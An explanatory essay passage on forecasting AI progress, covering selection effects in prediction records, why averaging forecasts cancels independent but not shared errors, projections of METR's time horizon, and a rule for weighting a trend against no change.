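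AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) counts one hit among five settled predictions. This is weak evidence that people generally overestimate AI, because the site records the "loudest" public claims, and people get attention by saying something extreme. The one hit is the olympiad gold medal, which the tournament's forecasters had considered very unlikely. The site and the tournament sample different people, so both records can be accurate.

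Cultured meat, which companies grow from animal cells, shows the same selection effect more clearly. Companies and journalists repeatedly predicted when it would reach shops, and progress was slower than they predicted. Start-up founders have a reason to name an early date because they need to interest investors. People who think the product will never be cheap enough seldom publish a date. A collection of dated predictions will therefore come mostly from optimists, even if the average expert was always sceptical.

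The selection of benchmarks favours rising scores, since new tests start with low scores and researchers largely stop using them near 100 per cent. Results on different tests are also far from independent. One good language model can raise scores on MATH, MMLU and QuALITY together, so three wrong forecasts may reflect a single mistake. The evidence that forecasters underestimated progress on AI benchmarks is still fairly strong, since it comes from different groups in 2021, 2022 and 2025, but it doesn't support correcting forecasts about hydrogen, robots or public opinion in the same way.

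### What averaging can cancel

Combining forecasts produced the most reliable gain in these records. Taking the median of all participants' forecasts in the 2022 tournament improved accuracy by roughly one standard deviation, enough to move an average participant ahead of about five-sixths of the others. There was weak evidence that the median was more accurate than a forecast of no change, and no evidence that it was more accurate than extending the trend. *AIA Forecaster* (2025) describes the same benefit in other fields, where combined forecasts often beat experts. Combining also helps forecasters who are already skilled. In tournaments that *The Reasoning Under Uncertainty Trap* (2024) discusses, combined forecasts had a Brier score of 0.146 for superforecasters and 0.195 for ordinary participants.

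Arithmetic guarantees some of the gain from averaging forecasts. Suppose one person gives an event 10 per cent and another gives it 50. If it happens, their squared errors are 0.81 and 0.25, an average of 0.53, while their mean forecast of 30 per cent has an error of 0.49. If it doesn't happen, the average error is 0.13 and the mean forecast's is 0.09. Either way, the mean forecast's error is lower by 0.04, which is the variance of the two forecasts. A mean forecast can never do worse than its members do on average, so beating that average doesn't show that the crowd knows anything, and beating a simple rule is a better test.

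How much further averaging helps depends on why people are wrong. Let every forecaster share an error b, and let each also have an independent error with variance s². The expected squared error of the mean of n forecasts is then:

b² + s²/n

Averaging forecasts reduces forecasters' individual errors but not the bias they share. Suppose the shared bias is 10 points and the individual errors are independent, with a standard deviation of 20 points. One forecaster's typical error is then about 22 points. Averaging 25 forecasts reduces it to about 11, and averaging a million still leaves it at about 10.

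The February 2025 projections of METR's time horizon had this problem. They were 60 minutes for no change, 82 for constant gain and 146 for constant growth. Since the quantity grows by multiplication, it makes sense to average in doublings, which means taking the geometric mean:

(60 × 82 × 146)^(1/3) ≈ 90 minutes

The measured value was 320 minutes. All three projections started from the same 60 minutes and were too low, so no weighted average of them could have reached it. Adding the faster trend that METR had seen among 2024 models, which gave 370 minutes, would have produced a range that contained the measured value. The geometric mean of the two growth projections alone is 232 minutes. A forecaster who wants to gain from combining estimates should therefore look for ones that could be wrong for different reasons, such as one from the long trend, one from the recent trend and one from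 somebody who works on the next model.

Asking one source repeatedly adds less than asking different sources. The Forecasting Research Institute's *LLMs Are Closing the Gap on Human Superforecasters* describes one of the best AI forecasting systems, which generates eight forecasts and averages them. Averaging reduces the random variation between runs but keeps any mistake the model makes every time.

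Discussion can also turn independent errors into shared ones. Participants in the 2022 tournament forecast what the most expensive AI training run would cost by 2030. A reader of a post on the blog Planned Obsolescence noticed that the experts started with much higher figures than the superforecasters and lowered them after talking, while the superforecasters raised theirs only slightly. Both groups ended at $100 million to $180 million. The blog's author expected a run to pass $1 billion by 2025. If that forecast was closer to the truth, the discussion moved the experts in the wrong direction. Organisers can keep the private answers given before discussion and publish a combined estimate from those alongside the final one.

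### When to move from no change to the trend

A forecaster who combines no change with a trend has to decide how much weight the trend deserves. The random-walk model that Farmer and Lafond used for technology costs suggests a rule. On a scale where the trend is straight, such as doublings, take these two quantities:

- T, the total change over the whole record
- N, the change that random steps alone would typically produce over the same time, which is the standard deviation of the yearly changes multiplied by the square root of the number of years

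Then:

weight on the trend = 1 − N²/T², or zero if T is smaller than N

The forecast is today's value plus that share of the gain the trend predicts. For a four-year record in which yearly changes vary by half a doubling, N is 0.5 × √4, or one doubling.

| Total change in four years (doublings) | Weight on the trend |
|---|---|
| 1 or less | 0% |
| 1.5 | 56% |
| 2 | 75% |
| 4 | 94% |

If the past change (T) is no larger than chance would produce (N), there is no good evidence of a trend, and the forecaster should stay with today's value. Once T is twice N, most of the weight should move to the trend. N should be larger if good years tend to follow good years, and with only three or four data points it is a rough guess. The rule is also no use for a task on which every system still scores zero, since T is then zero.

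METR's time horizon doubled about four times in the two years between GPT-4 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Even if growth varied by half a doubling from year to year, the rule gives the trend 97 per cent of the weight. A forecaster in February 2025 therefore had almost no reason to adjust the trend forecast towards the then-current horizon of 60 minutes.

Choosing which trend to use was harder. Todd writes that in early 2025 nobody knew whether the faster progress since 2024 would last, and that his forecasts often fell halfway between the old pace and the new one. Those forecasts underestimated progress, though choosing a middle pace was sensible at the time. He could then write down both projections and check which came closer to each new result. He says he had corrected his forecasts by the end of the year.

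### Signs of overcorrecting

Forecasters who have just been too cautious can easily count the same surprise twice. In August 2025, GPT-5's horizon of 214 minutes was about double what the old trend had implied. A forecaster could respond by starting from the new level, switching to the faster pace, or doing both. For Claude Opus 4.5, released 109 days later, starting from 214 minutes and keeping the old doubling time of 212 days gives a forecast of 306 minutes. Also switching to the faster doubling time of 104 days gives 442. METR measured 320 minutes, close to the forecast that changed only the starting level, though the measurement's interval was wide enough to include both forecasts.

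The respondents who answered the FrontierMath question after o3 may have made this mistake, because a single result had raised the best score from 2 to 24 per cent. The Epoch AI reviewer admits to something similar. He had thought 75 per cent was a reasonable forecast for the end of 2025, but the result was 40.7 per cent.

Another sign is a forecast that ignores the maximum possible score. Some respondents predicted RE-Bench scores above the maximum of about 1.82. Those who expected 88 per cent or more on SWE-bench Verified stayed within the limit of 100, but some of them argued that scores usually rise quickly to saturation once they start to climb, and this time the scores stopped at 81 per cent.

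A forecaster can also record where each result fell within their forecast range. Over many questions, about half the results should be above the median forecast. An unbiased forecaster has a 1 in 32 chance of seeing six independent results in a row fall on the same side of the median. If a forecaster used to be surprised by results above the median, a run of results below it suggests that they have overcorrected.

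The list should separate different kinds of question, because a correction for one may be wrong for another. The AI Digest's respondents were right to expect large gains on benchmarks, but they also expected public concern about technology to rise more than fourfold, and the poll measuring it showed a rise from 0.45 to 0.625 per cent. Nothing in that poll's record suggested rapid growth, and repeating the old figure would have produced about an eighth of their error.
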